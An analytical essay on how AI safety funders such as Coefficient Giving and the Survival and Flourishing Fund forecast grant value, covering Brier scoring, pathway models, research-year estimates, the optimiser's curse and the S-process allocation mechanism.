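# Forecasting the value of AI safety research and checking funders' judgements

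## What safety funders must forecast and how forecasts are scored

AI safety research aims to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, including human extinction. Some of it is technical, such as finding out what goals a trained system has learned or keeping a capable system under human control. Most funders also count related work on security and on training new researchers. AI companies do some of this work themselves. Philanthropists, and more recently governments, pay for much of the rest.

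A safety funder with limited money has to estimate what a proposal is worth before any results exist. This advance estimate, which economists call "ex ante", is hard to make because the benefit, if there is one, lies in making some future disaster slightly less likely. A retrospective evaluation, which judges the project's value once the results are in, comes years later or not at all.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on course for 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million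 in grants, which the fund calculated from twelve recommenders' separate valuations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round came to $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than double the top of the $14–28 million range the fund had announced beforehand. Manifund is itself a funding platform, where donors and "regrantors" (individuals with a budget to spend at their own discretion) back public proposals. About $5.9 million passed through it in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026.

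The Long-Term Future Fund, the first funder of many projects in the field, closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its parent, EA Funds, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects, at £50,000 to £1 million each. A UK government press release of February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round that summer, but the Institute now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

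Any method of judging proposals has to be worth the staff time it takes, because funders are short of time as well as money. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work and has cut its procedures in response. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A post from inside the organisation, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, adds that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year. The shortage of time matters most for small grants. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) complains that every funder rebuilds the same picture of an applicant from scratch. His project later ran a $1 million round, which drew 581 applications and made 33 grants averaging about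 $30,000. A week of careful forecasting could cost a noticeable part of a grant that size.

### Three things to forecast

Suppose a team of three asks for $400,000 over two years to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false. The team works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. A funder could forecast at least three different things about the proposal.

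A milestone forecast gives the probability of an event that can be checked. For example, the funder might give a 70% chance that within 20 months the team will release the detector, along with a paper showing that it catches at least four in five planted lies in two openly available models. Anyone can check this within two years.

Funders must also forecast whether others will use the result. For example, a funder might give a 10% chance that a leading AI company will run the detector as part of its pre-release testing within four years. This forecast is slower and harder to check. Companies do not always disclose their testing methods, and a company may use a later version of the idea that nobody traces back to the grant.

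Suppose the detector lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%. That would be an enormous return on $400,000, but no observation could confirm it, because we see only one course of history. The absence of a catastrophe would have a probability of 90.01% if the detector had this effect and 90% if it had none, so observing it would favour the first hypothesis over the second by a factor of about 1.0001. A catastrophe would be nearly as uninformative, and there might be nobody left to study it. Experts can still review the detector's history and argue about how much it mattered, but that only produces another estimate.

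Whether a project delivers its planned output is only loosely related to the other outcomes funders must forecast. A paper can appear on schedule and change nothing. A widely used detector could even raise the risk if companies trust it too much and release systems they would otherwise have held back. A project that fails may save other teams from trying the same approach. Delivery probably makes a reduction in risk more likely on average, but it is almost no guide to the size of the reduction.

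In practice, funders mostly forecast what they can check. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives examples from Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups across its causes: a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date, an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew a grant, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work very good after two years. The last comes closest to a forecast of the work's value, but it depends on the expert's opinion. Only 13% of the organisation's predictions were for four or more years ahead.

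### What the grant changed, and how unevenly value falls

The counterfactual value of a grant is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, so knowing what a project achieved is not enough to determine what the grant achieved. Suppose the detector project is worth 100 units, and there was a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for all of it. The grant's credit for the project then drops from 100 to 40. But if the other funder would have paid, the grant also freed that funder's $400,000 for its next-best project. If that project is worth 30 units, the grant gains 0.6 × 30 = 18, for a total of 58. Nobody observes the 60% or the 30, before or after the grant, so a retrospective evaluation has to guess at them too.

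This correction matters in AI safety because the same donors give to several funders, so money from "another funder" can come from the same donor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors to Coefficient Giving, is also paying for $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, according to Manifund. He and Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, also contribute to Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme.

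The other complication is that value may be spread very unevenly across projects. If 90 of 100 equal-sized grants achieve nothing, nine are worth 1 unit each and one is worth 91, that one grant accounts for 91% of the total value. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed. A funder who backed the nine modest successes and rejected the big one would do very well on a count of successes but capture only 9% of the value. Reviews of finished grants have the same problem. An evaluator who picks 20 of the 100 at random has an 80% chance of missing the big one, and will then typically estimate the average grant's value at about 0.09 units when the true figure is 1.

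Hits-based giving, the policy of funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for them, makes most sense if a few projects produce most of the value. EA Funds thinks they do. It told prospective donors to its new fund that most grants will achieve little or nothing and that the occasional "home run" makes up for the rest. This is limited evidence, because it is a statement of strategy from a fund that was raising money at the time. The pattern is plausible for research in general, but establishing it for AI safety would require measuring the value of many finished projects, including the rare large successes.

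### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Milestone forecasts are less ambitious than estimates of value, but they generate data and can be scored in a standard way. A good forecaster needs two separate qualities.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Prieto imagines a stock market that is flat overall, in which someone gives every randomly chosen share a 50% chance of rising next month. About half of them do rise, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but will never make any money because the forecasts lack resolution, the extent to which probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not.

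The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if always right and 1 if always wrong, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event's real chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

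To see where a score comes from, group the forecasts by the probability stated. In a group where the stated probability is p and a share f of the events came true, the average squared error is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first part, averaged over all the groups with larger groups counting for more, is the forecaster's miscalibration. The second part is the uncertainty that remains inside the groups. Averaged in the same way, it equals the variance of all the outcomes together minus the spread of the groups' shares around the overall share, and that spread is the resolution. So:

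Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance

If a share b of all the events happened, the outcome variance is b(1 − b), which depends on the questions and not on the forecaster's skill.

For example, a funder gives five milestones a 70% chance, and four of them happen. It gives five others a 30% chance, and one happens. Half of the ten milestones happened, so b is 0.5.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share true | (Stated − share)² | (Share − 0.5)² |
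|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Miscalibration is 0.01, resolution is 0.09 and outcome variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same score. Eight forecasts were on the correct side of 0.5 and missed by 0.3, and two were on the wrong side and missed by 0.7, so the average is (8 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.17.

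Ten forecasts are too few to show that this funder was too timid, even though forecasts of 80% and 20% would have scored 0.16. With five events at each probability, a 70% forecast would be perfectly calibrated only if three and a half events came true, so anyone forecasting 70% and 30% here would have recorded a miscalibration of at least 0.01. Open Philanthropy's dashboards show the uncertainty from small samples by drawing a 90% credible interval around each observed frequency. By the formula Prieto gives, four successes out of five yield an interval from roughly 42% to 94%. A funder who makes only a handful of grants a year will therefore need a long time to collect enough forecasts for a usable calibration curve.

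Comparing scores between funders is also risky, because the outcome variance can differ between their sets of questions. The benchmark of 0.25 for blind guessing is suitable when about half the events happen. This was true of Open Philanthropy's predictions, whose overall score was somewhat better than 0.25. When only one event in ten happens, a person who knows only that rate can predict 10% every time and score 0.09, which looks far better than the 0.17 above but requires no insight into any particular project.

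### Why milestone scores miss the large successes

Suppose three funders each forecast the chance that each of the 100 grants in the earlier example will be the big success, the one worth 91 units. The first has no idea and gives every grant 1%. The second is good at spotting promising grants and gives 20% to five of them, including the winner, and 0% to the other 95. The third doesn't believe in big successes and gives every grant 0%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.0099, 0.0080 and 0.0100. But if each had the money for only five grants, the second funder would secure at least 91 of the 100 units, while the first, picking at random, would have a 5% chance of doing so.

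That is the outcome when funders forecast the big success itself. Ordinary milestones are less closely tied to that success. A paper can come out on time whether the project is the one worth 91 or one of the ninety worth nothing, so a funder could predict publication dates very well without any view about which paper will matter. The plain average also gives every question the same weight, although Manifund records grants from Coefficient Giving as small as $12,000 and as large as $160 million. Under the procedure Prieto describes, predictions enter the database after a grant is approved, so if a funder rejects a proposal that becomes the most valuable project of the decade with someone else's money, the funder's score doesn't reflect the mistake. A milestone record can usefully show whether events a funder gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but a funder who does well on that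 measure may not be good at finding the rare large success.

There are four main views about what funders should do. The first is to estimate, however roughly, each step from delivering the research to reducing risk, and fund whatever offers the most expected benefit per dollar. The second is to give budgets to well-informed individuals and let them act on judgement they cannot fully explain. The third is to write down checkable predictions, score them and learn from the errors. The fourth is to pay for work once its results are in, which avoids much of the forecasting. The choice depends a good deal on whether anyone can measure the value of finished safety research, whether advance judgements predict which research succeeds, whether feedback makes funders better forecasters, and whether structured panels, which combine experts' estimates by a fixed procedure, do better than a capable individual.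 If nobody can measure the value of finished work even roughly, funders have little basis for paying by results. If advance judgements are close to guesswork, the first two approaches are both unreliable, and funders might do better to spread their money widely and spend less time choosing.

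## The case for calculating expected benefit

Anyone who approves a grant has decided, at least roughly, that the benefit is worth the money. Supporters of calculating expected benefit think funders should make that decision explicit by putting a number on each step from the grant to the reduction in risk. If a grantmaker writes down a 30% chance that an AI company will adopt the work, a sceptical colleague can ask why it isn't 3%, and both can see how much the answer changes the expected benefit. The colleague would have nothing definite to dispute if the grantmaker said only that the proposal looked strong.

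Supporters claim only that a poor estimate is easier to correct once it is written down, not that anyone can measure these quantities well. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates direct estimates of risk reduction as feasible "with effort". How far the supporters' claim holds depends on how people do the calculations.

### Pathway models

A pathway model splits the benefit into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, sketched one for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford University. The idea was that GovAI puts people who understand the risks into positions where they can influence how a company handles artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking.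 He used these inputs:

- a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030;
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens by then;
- a 90% chance that the builder is DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, if it happens in Britain;
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that things go well, thanks to GovAI.

The product is 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, so GovAI lowers existential risk by about 0.16 percentage points (16 basis points). Sempere published half that, 0.081%. Multiplying by the 50% starting chance as well gives his figure, but that chance doesn't belong in the product because the 5-point rise is already a change in the overall chance of a good outcome.

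Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1–30% for AGI before 2030, 10–50% for Britain, 80–100% for DeepMind, and a gain of 0.1 to 10 points from GovAI's work. The published answer rose more than sixfold, to 0.52%, which the ranges don't seem to support. If each is an independent lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability inside the stated range, which is the convention he describes, the product averages about 0.05%, a tenth of the published figure and a third of 0.16%. Most of the fall from 0.16% comes from the GovAI input, which Sempere says he changed his mind about while writing the range. The 90% range for the product runs from roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%, a factor of several hundred.

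The last input has the least evidence behind it. Sempere chose 5 points mainly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had gone on to lead long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called this method "very crude" and thought a better estimate could be anywhere from below 0.5% to above 5%. The calculation also values the whole organisation, which tends to overstate the benefit of the 2018 grant, since the grant was for $429,770 and other funders might have replaced it. But it leaves out any benefit GovAI might have if AGI arrives after 2030 or outside Britain, which could make the estimate too low.

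The slip in the arithmetic is visible only because Sempere published his inputs, and a reader who thinks 30% is far too high for Britain can put in 5% and get a new answer in seconds. Supporters say explicit models make this kind of checking and revision possible, and this example supports them, though a funder couldn't rely on the model's answer to within a factor of ten.

### What a basis point is worth

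To decide whether a project is worth funding, a funder needs a price for risk reduction as well as an estimate of it. *.01% Fund*, a proposal for a new funding body, suggested backing projects that could reduce existential risk for between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point. At those prices, 16 basis points would be worth $1.6–16 billion, and even 5 would be worth $0.5–5 billion. GovAI's budget was far smaller, so Sempere concluded that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity if his estimate was right.

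Others have named similar prices. *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism* found that a collection of them clustered around $1 billion per basis point, and the median in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* works out at about $460 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who discuss a number on the same forum don't arrive at their estimates independently. The figures themselves can also be rough. A note added to *.01% Fund* in September 2022 calls its figures "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". When *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* invited readers to name a price, one replied that they were now more interested in the methods than the estimates.

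Using these prices also requires judging probabilities too small for anyone to have reliable intuitions about. The $400,000 lie detector in the earlier example would be worth funding at $1 billion per basis point if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 25 million. A grantmaker probably couldn't tell one in 25 million from one in a billion by thinking about it. A price is more useful as a check on the estimates. If the detector removed a basis point of risk for $400,000, and other grants did equally well, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is on course to commit in 2026 would remove 25 percentage points of risk, but the total risk in the example was only 10%. So most proposals must reduce risk by far less per dollar, however persuasive each one's pathway looks.

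### Problems of unknown difficulty

Pathway models require an estimate of how much a project helps, but for basic research nobody knows how much work the problem will take. Cotton-Barratt (2014) addressed this uncertainty in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumed that a problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in resources, and that spending less than D achieves nothing while spending D solves the problem completely. If even the order of magnitude of D is unknown, he proposed treating D as log-uniform between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, so that every tenfold range between them is equally likely.

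The chance that D lies below some amount z is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), and the chance that it lies in the next small unit after z is 1/(z ln(y/x)). Suppose people have already spent z without success. Everything below z is ruled out, and the chance that D lies above it was ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). Dividing the second expression by this one gives the chance that the next unit solves the problem, given that it is still unsolved:

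1 / (z ln(y/z))

The lower limit x has dropped out, which is convenient because nobody knows it. Cotton-Barratt gives the same formula in an earlier essay.

Suppose the world has spent $1 billion on a safety problem and the most it could plausibly take is $1,000 billion. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so another $1 million has a 1/(1,000 × 6.9) chance of solving the problem, or about 0.014%. The upper limit matters surprisingly little. The chance would be 0.022% with a limit of $100 billion and 0.007% with a limit of a million billion dollars, so raising the limit ten-thousandfold only cuts the chance to a third. Past spending matters much more. If the world had already spent $10 billion and the limit were still $1,000 billion, another $1 million would have only a 0.002% chance of solving the problem.

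Solving a problem is often worth less than it seems, because someone else would have solved it later. Cotton-Barratt therefore counts only the benefit of having the solution sooner. If others spend R a year on the problem, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years. In his simplest version, an extra dollar is worth about pB/(R ln(y/z)), where B is the benefit of having the solution for one year and p is the chance that the problem is solved before spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion he guessed R = $5 billion, B = $1,000 billion, p = 0.5 and y/z = 100, which gives $22 of benefit per dollar. He offered this as a first pass that might justify a more careful calculation.

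That formula doesn't quite fit AI safety, because a solution that arrives after a catastrophe is worthless. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* offers a more suitable version, which assumes that the rest of the world will spend a known total and that extra work counts only if it completes a solution that would otherwise have fallen short. Suppose other funders will take total spending from $1 billion to $10 billion before dangerous systems arrive. An extra $1 million then helps only if the difficulty lies between $10 billion and $10.001 billion. As of today, the chance of that is 1/(10,000 × 6.9), or 0.0014 percentage points, a tenth of the first answer. If solving the problem would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points, the grant costs about $140 million per basis point of risk reduction, compared with $14 million without the correction. Because safety budgets are growing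 so fast, a funder who uses past spending in the formula will greatly overrate the next grant.

The model also fits poorly when a problem is impossible, gives partial benefits long before anyone solves it, or is already known to be nowhere near a solution. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges most of this. One reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* questioned a closely related distribution and asked for real examples that the model would fit, which seems the right request. The model is most useful for comparing whole research areas. It gives the same value to every project of the same size within an area, so it can't help a funder choose between two teams working on the same problem.

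### Counting research years

A funder can also estimate an intermediate product, such as the amount of research done, instead of the final benefit. Analysts working for the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, did this for programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them.

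The analysts weight research by who does it, its topic and when it is done. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Work done a year later counts 20% less. The analysts multiply these weights, add up the results over a career of up to 60 years and subtract what the same people would have done without the programme.

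The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, they would have done nothing relevant. That makes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total, which gives the programme a score of 58 research years per $1 million. This calculation leaves out the 20% discount. With the discount, 58 years of work starting two years from now count as about three, and the score falls to about 3.

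The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
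| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

According to the table, a party at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, does about 170 times as much good per dollar as paying an excellent scientist to work on safety. The analysts very roughly estimated how many people stayed for more than five minutes and assumed that each would shift their research very slightly towards safety for many years. They estimated the shift by asking practitioners what they believed about it, since nobody had observed it. They adjusted the answers for consistency and admitted that this was "not a robust method" for so important an input. They recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. Until someone does that, the figure of 29,000 is little more than a guess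 about the shift, multiplied by the size of the audience.

The student models have the same weakness. Plausible views about which research topics matter could change the result by three orders of magnitude, while sizeable changes to wages, fixed costs or job prospects moved it much less. A funder choosing between these programmes should therefore spend its time on relevance rather than budgets. The analysts called most of their inputs "first-pass guesses". One reader of the post asked which inputs came from data and which from the Center's own views, and another couldn't find in the published code the tenfold ability that the table assigns to the directly funded scientist.

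A later exchange shows the benefit of a shared unit more clearly. A commenter applied it to AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers. If the camp produces one new researcher per $30,000 and each does ten research years, it yields 333 research years per $1 million. Joel Becker, whom METR, an AI evaluation organisation, lists as former staff with a background in academic economics, replied that this was significantly too optimistic. The Center's method counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and at a 20% annual discount even an endless career is worth only five years of present work, so no researcher could contribute ten. The commenter recalculated with 4.5 years each and half the participants becoming scientists, and got about 75. Allowing three years for newcomers to get started would halve that. Two short objections were enough to cut the estimate by more than three-quarters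 because the commenter had stated the assumptions behind it. Neither of them examined the Center's weights, which treat a professor as worth a hundred engineers and may be wrong.

### Forecasts with and without the grant

Pathway models and research years both need someone to guess the grant's effect. FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate the effect by forecasting the same event at different levels of funding. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, it applied its tool to 18 AI safety proposals seeking money at the end of July 2026. For each, it estimated the chance of a chosen outcome if the donor gave nothing, part of the sum or the full sum. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

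Each outcome required a named outsider to take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work by 31 December 2028. For ControlAI, a campaign group, this meant having 250 parliamentarians from outside the US on its public statements. For AI Safety Camp, it meant that established safety organisations had adopted two of the camp's outputs.

Funded projects tend to be better, so a forecaster who asks how often they succeed will credit the money for some success that came from the applicants' quality. FutureSearch addressed this by asking what would change if this donor gave, including whether other donors would fill the gap. For Timaeus, a technical research group, full funding of $589,000 raised the chance by only 3 points. The forecaster found that Timaeus had merged into Resolution, the new organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million, so the extra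 money would make little difference. A donor who had read only the old proposal could easily have missed the merger.

FutureSearch sorted its results by the gain from full funding, with a warning that the order didn't imply worthiness. The order changes a great deal when the gain is divided by the sum asked:

| Proposal | Sum asked | Gain in probability | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1,000,000 | 31 points | 3.1 |
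| Evitable | $1,490,000 | 26 points | 1.7 |
| Thane Ruthenis, world models | $200,000 | 13 points | 6.5 |
| Abram Demski, Understanding Trust | $144,000 | 11 points | 7.6 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 10 points | 20.0 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 3 points | 0.5 |

AI Safety Camp rises from joint twelfth to first, while ControlAI falls from first to sixth. Evitable, another campaign group, drops from second into the bottom half. A donor still shouldn't fund the camp on this ranking alone, because the forecasts are for different outcomes, 250 parliamentarians for ControlAI and two adopted outputs for the camp. ControlAI would be the better buy if its outcome were worth at least six and a half times as much as the camp's, but the forecasts don't measure what either outcome is worth. Averages also don't show the effect of the next dollar. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points and the remaining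 $750,000 adds 16, so the first part of the grant looks nearly three times as efficient as the rest.

None of the forecasts had resolved when FutureSearch published them. The company reports that its tool beats leading off-the-shelf AI agents on thousands of other questions, but it sells the tool, and accuracy on those questions doesn't establish how well language models predict research results. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to another AI agent, whose starting probabilities differed by 4, 16 and 17 points. Such gaps are larger than most of the gains in the list. They might partly cancel, since an agent that overestimates a project's chances without a grant may overestimate them equally with one, but FutureSearch compared only the starting probabilities.

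Even in 2029, a donor will be able to check at most one of each project's three forecasts against a result, because each project will have received only one amount. Scoring can show whether the probabilities were sound on average, but the gain, which is the number a donor needs, will always be an estimate.

### Invented inputs and missing harms

Critics of these methods object first that the inputs are invented, which is largely true. GovAI's 5 points and the conference-goers' change of direction are guesses, and in Sempere's wider experiment the same researcher's estimates often did not overlap when the method changed. The usual reply is that a funder who refuses to write down numbers still relies on guesses of the same quality, but doesn't see them. I can't rebut this reply when the funder really does reason step by step.

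The case for calculating expected benefit is weaker when an experienced grantmaker can recognise good projects but can't split them into steps, because breaking that judgement into five made-up probabilities could easily make it worse.

False precision is easier to deal with, because a funder can give ranges or orders of magnitude. A figure like 0.081% implies that the second digit is known when even the first is in doubt. Precision also matters less when the decision isn't close. If GovAI's true effect were a hundredth of the 16 basis points, it would still be worth $16 million at the lower price. But this argument covers only random mistakes. If people who build pathway models tend to leave out the ways a project can fail, every proposal will easily clear the bar, and the bar will no longer separate good proposals from bad ones.

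Ignoring possible harm is a more serious fault. Research that helps people understand or steer AI systems can also help companies build more capable ones sooner. Sempere's ranges couldn't include this harm because he cut off every input at zero. The worked examples for the Center for AI Safety likewise compare safety research only with work that has no value, not with work that does harm. Harm is easy to add to the calculation. Suppose GovAI had a 70% chance of improving the odds by 5 points and a 30% chance of worsening them by 5. The expected improvement would be 2 points, and the estimate would fall from 0.16% to about 0.065%. If the two chances were equal, the estimate would be zero. Whether the estimate is positive or negative can therefore depend on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate, and estimating the other inputs more carefully doesn't help.

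### The optimiser's curse

A funder whose estimates are right on average will still be disappointed by the grants it chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that picking the projects with the highest estimates favours those that were overestimated as well as those that are good. Its simplest example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth exactly zero and unbiased estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the funder overestimates the value of its choice by 0.85 on average. With a hundred such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.5. A funder who screens hundreds of applications with rough models is therefore highly prone to overestimating the grants it chooses.

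The standard reply is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected of a typical proposal before looking at this one. Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) recalls a similar paper from a year later that used the same approach. In the simplest case, with normal distributions, the corrected estimate is:

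prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = s² / (s² + n²)

Here s is the spread of true values among proposals and n is the typical size of the estimate's error. A noisy estimate gets a small w, so it moves most of the way to the prior.

Since the value of grants varies by multiples, it makes sense to apply this correction to powers of ten. Suppose the true values of about two-thirds of proposals lie within a factor of three of the typical one, so s is 0.5. A rough pathway model puts one proposal at 1,000 times the typical value, with an error of about a factor of ten, so n is 1 and w is 0.2. The estimate shrinks from three powers of ten to 0.6, or about 4 times the typical value. A careful study puts another proposal at 30 times the typical value, with an error of about a factor of three, so n and w are both 0.5. This estimate shrinks to about 5.5 times the typical value, which places the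 second proposal above the first. If both estimates had been equally noisy, shrinking would have lowered them without changing their order, so the correction affects the choice of grants mainly when some proposals have been studied much more closely than others.

The value of s is also unknown. If the value of safety research is more heavy-tailed, so that two-thirds of proposals lie within a factor of ten of the typical one, s is 1. The rough proposal's estimate then shrinks only to about 32 times the typical value and the careful one's to about 15 times, so the rough proposal again ranks higher. This agrees with Smith and Winkler's finding that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values lie further apart. Their 2007 correction changed the numbers behind that finding but not the pattern. A funder who believes in rare, enormous successes should therefore shrink estimates less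 and take more chances on striking but rough ones. If the funder thinks most projects are about equally good, they should hardly trust such estimates at all.

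## The case for backing informed individual judgement

Some funders doubt that any estimate can capture what matters most about a research proposal. Someone who has worked beside a young researcher for six months may know that she drops bad ideas quickly, and may have a strong sense that her odd-looking question is the right one. This knowledge is hard to express as a probability and even harder to pass on to a committee. Supporters of individual judgement therefore want to find the people who have it and give them money to award. They also think committees filter out unusual projects, because a proposal that needs several people's agreement is more likely to be approved if none of them finds it strange.

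### Hits-based giving

The best-known statement of this view came in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, described its approach as hits-based giving. He compared philanthropy with venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the profit, and argued that a funder can accept a 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. He also argued that if the best opportunities are ones most people overlook, a funder who insists on strong evidence, expert agreement or a complete written justification will miss many of them.

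The argument doesn't imply any particular failure rate. Suppose a safe grant is certain to produce 1 unit of value. A grant with a 10% chance of success is better only if success is worth more than 10 units, and one with a 2% chance only if success is worth more than 50. A funder whose grants nearly all succeed is probably turning down risky grants that are worth making. But frequent failure isn't evidence of skill, because a funder who chooses badly will also fail often.

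It takes a long time to tell a good hits-based funder from a bad one. Suppose 10% of one funder's grants succeed and only 5% of another's. The better funder has a 12% chance of making 20 grants without a success, and the worse one has a 36% chance. Twenty failures in a row would therefore be only about three times as likely from the worse funder. Hits-based funders are right to ask for patience, but a bad funder could use the same argument for years.

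### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to give individual enthusiasm a formal role through its S-process, short for "simulation process". *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with handing money to a foundation and deferring to its staff. In an S-process, several recommenders each describe what they would do with any given budget, and then compete to convince the funder. The steps are:

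1. The funder chooses the recommenders, who look through the applications.
2. Each recommender enters a marginal value function for each applicant. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. In 2021, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
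3. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, it gives a small part of one recommender's budget to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, counting what the others have already given.
4. The recommenders discuss the simulated grants and revise their curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), they vote on which disagreements to discuss, and their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.
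5. The funder enters similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much money each one directs, and can then adjust the grants.

For example, suppose recommenders A and B have $100,000 each, and the software allocates it in steps of $50,000. They give these values:

| Recommender and project | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A on X | 10 | 4 |
| A on Y | 6 | 3 |
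| B on Z | 9 | 5 |
| B on X | 7 | 2 |

A gives the first $50,000 to X, and B gives the first $50,000 to Z. On the second turn, A values starting Y at 6 and giving X more at 4, so A gives $50,000 to Y. B would have valued the first $50,000 for X at 7, but A has already provided it, and B values the next $50,000 for X at only 2. B values another $50,000 for Z at 5, so B gives it to Z. X and Y end up with $50,000 each and Z with $100,000, so B has fully funded Z even if A sees no merit in it.

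A committee that averaged the values would decide differently. If A and B each give zero to the project they didn't list, the first step of X averages 8.5 and the first step of Z averages 4.5. The second step of X and the first step of Y come next, at 3 each. X would get $100,000 and Z only $50,000, so averaging moves money from a project one person loves to one both like. Averaging also requires A's 10 to mean the same as B's 10. Taking turns doesn't, because the grants would stay the same if A multiplied every value by a hundred.

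Taking turns does give A a reason to hide enthusiasm for X. If A pretends that X is worth only 2, A's whole budget goes to Y, and B gives X $50,000 on the second turn because nobody else has. By A's true values, the money for X and Y is worth 19 instead of 16, and Z loses half its grant. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the process to some extent. He thinks it would be obvious if they did, and that the fund shuts out those who try.

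### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

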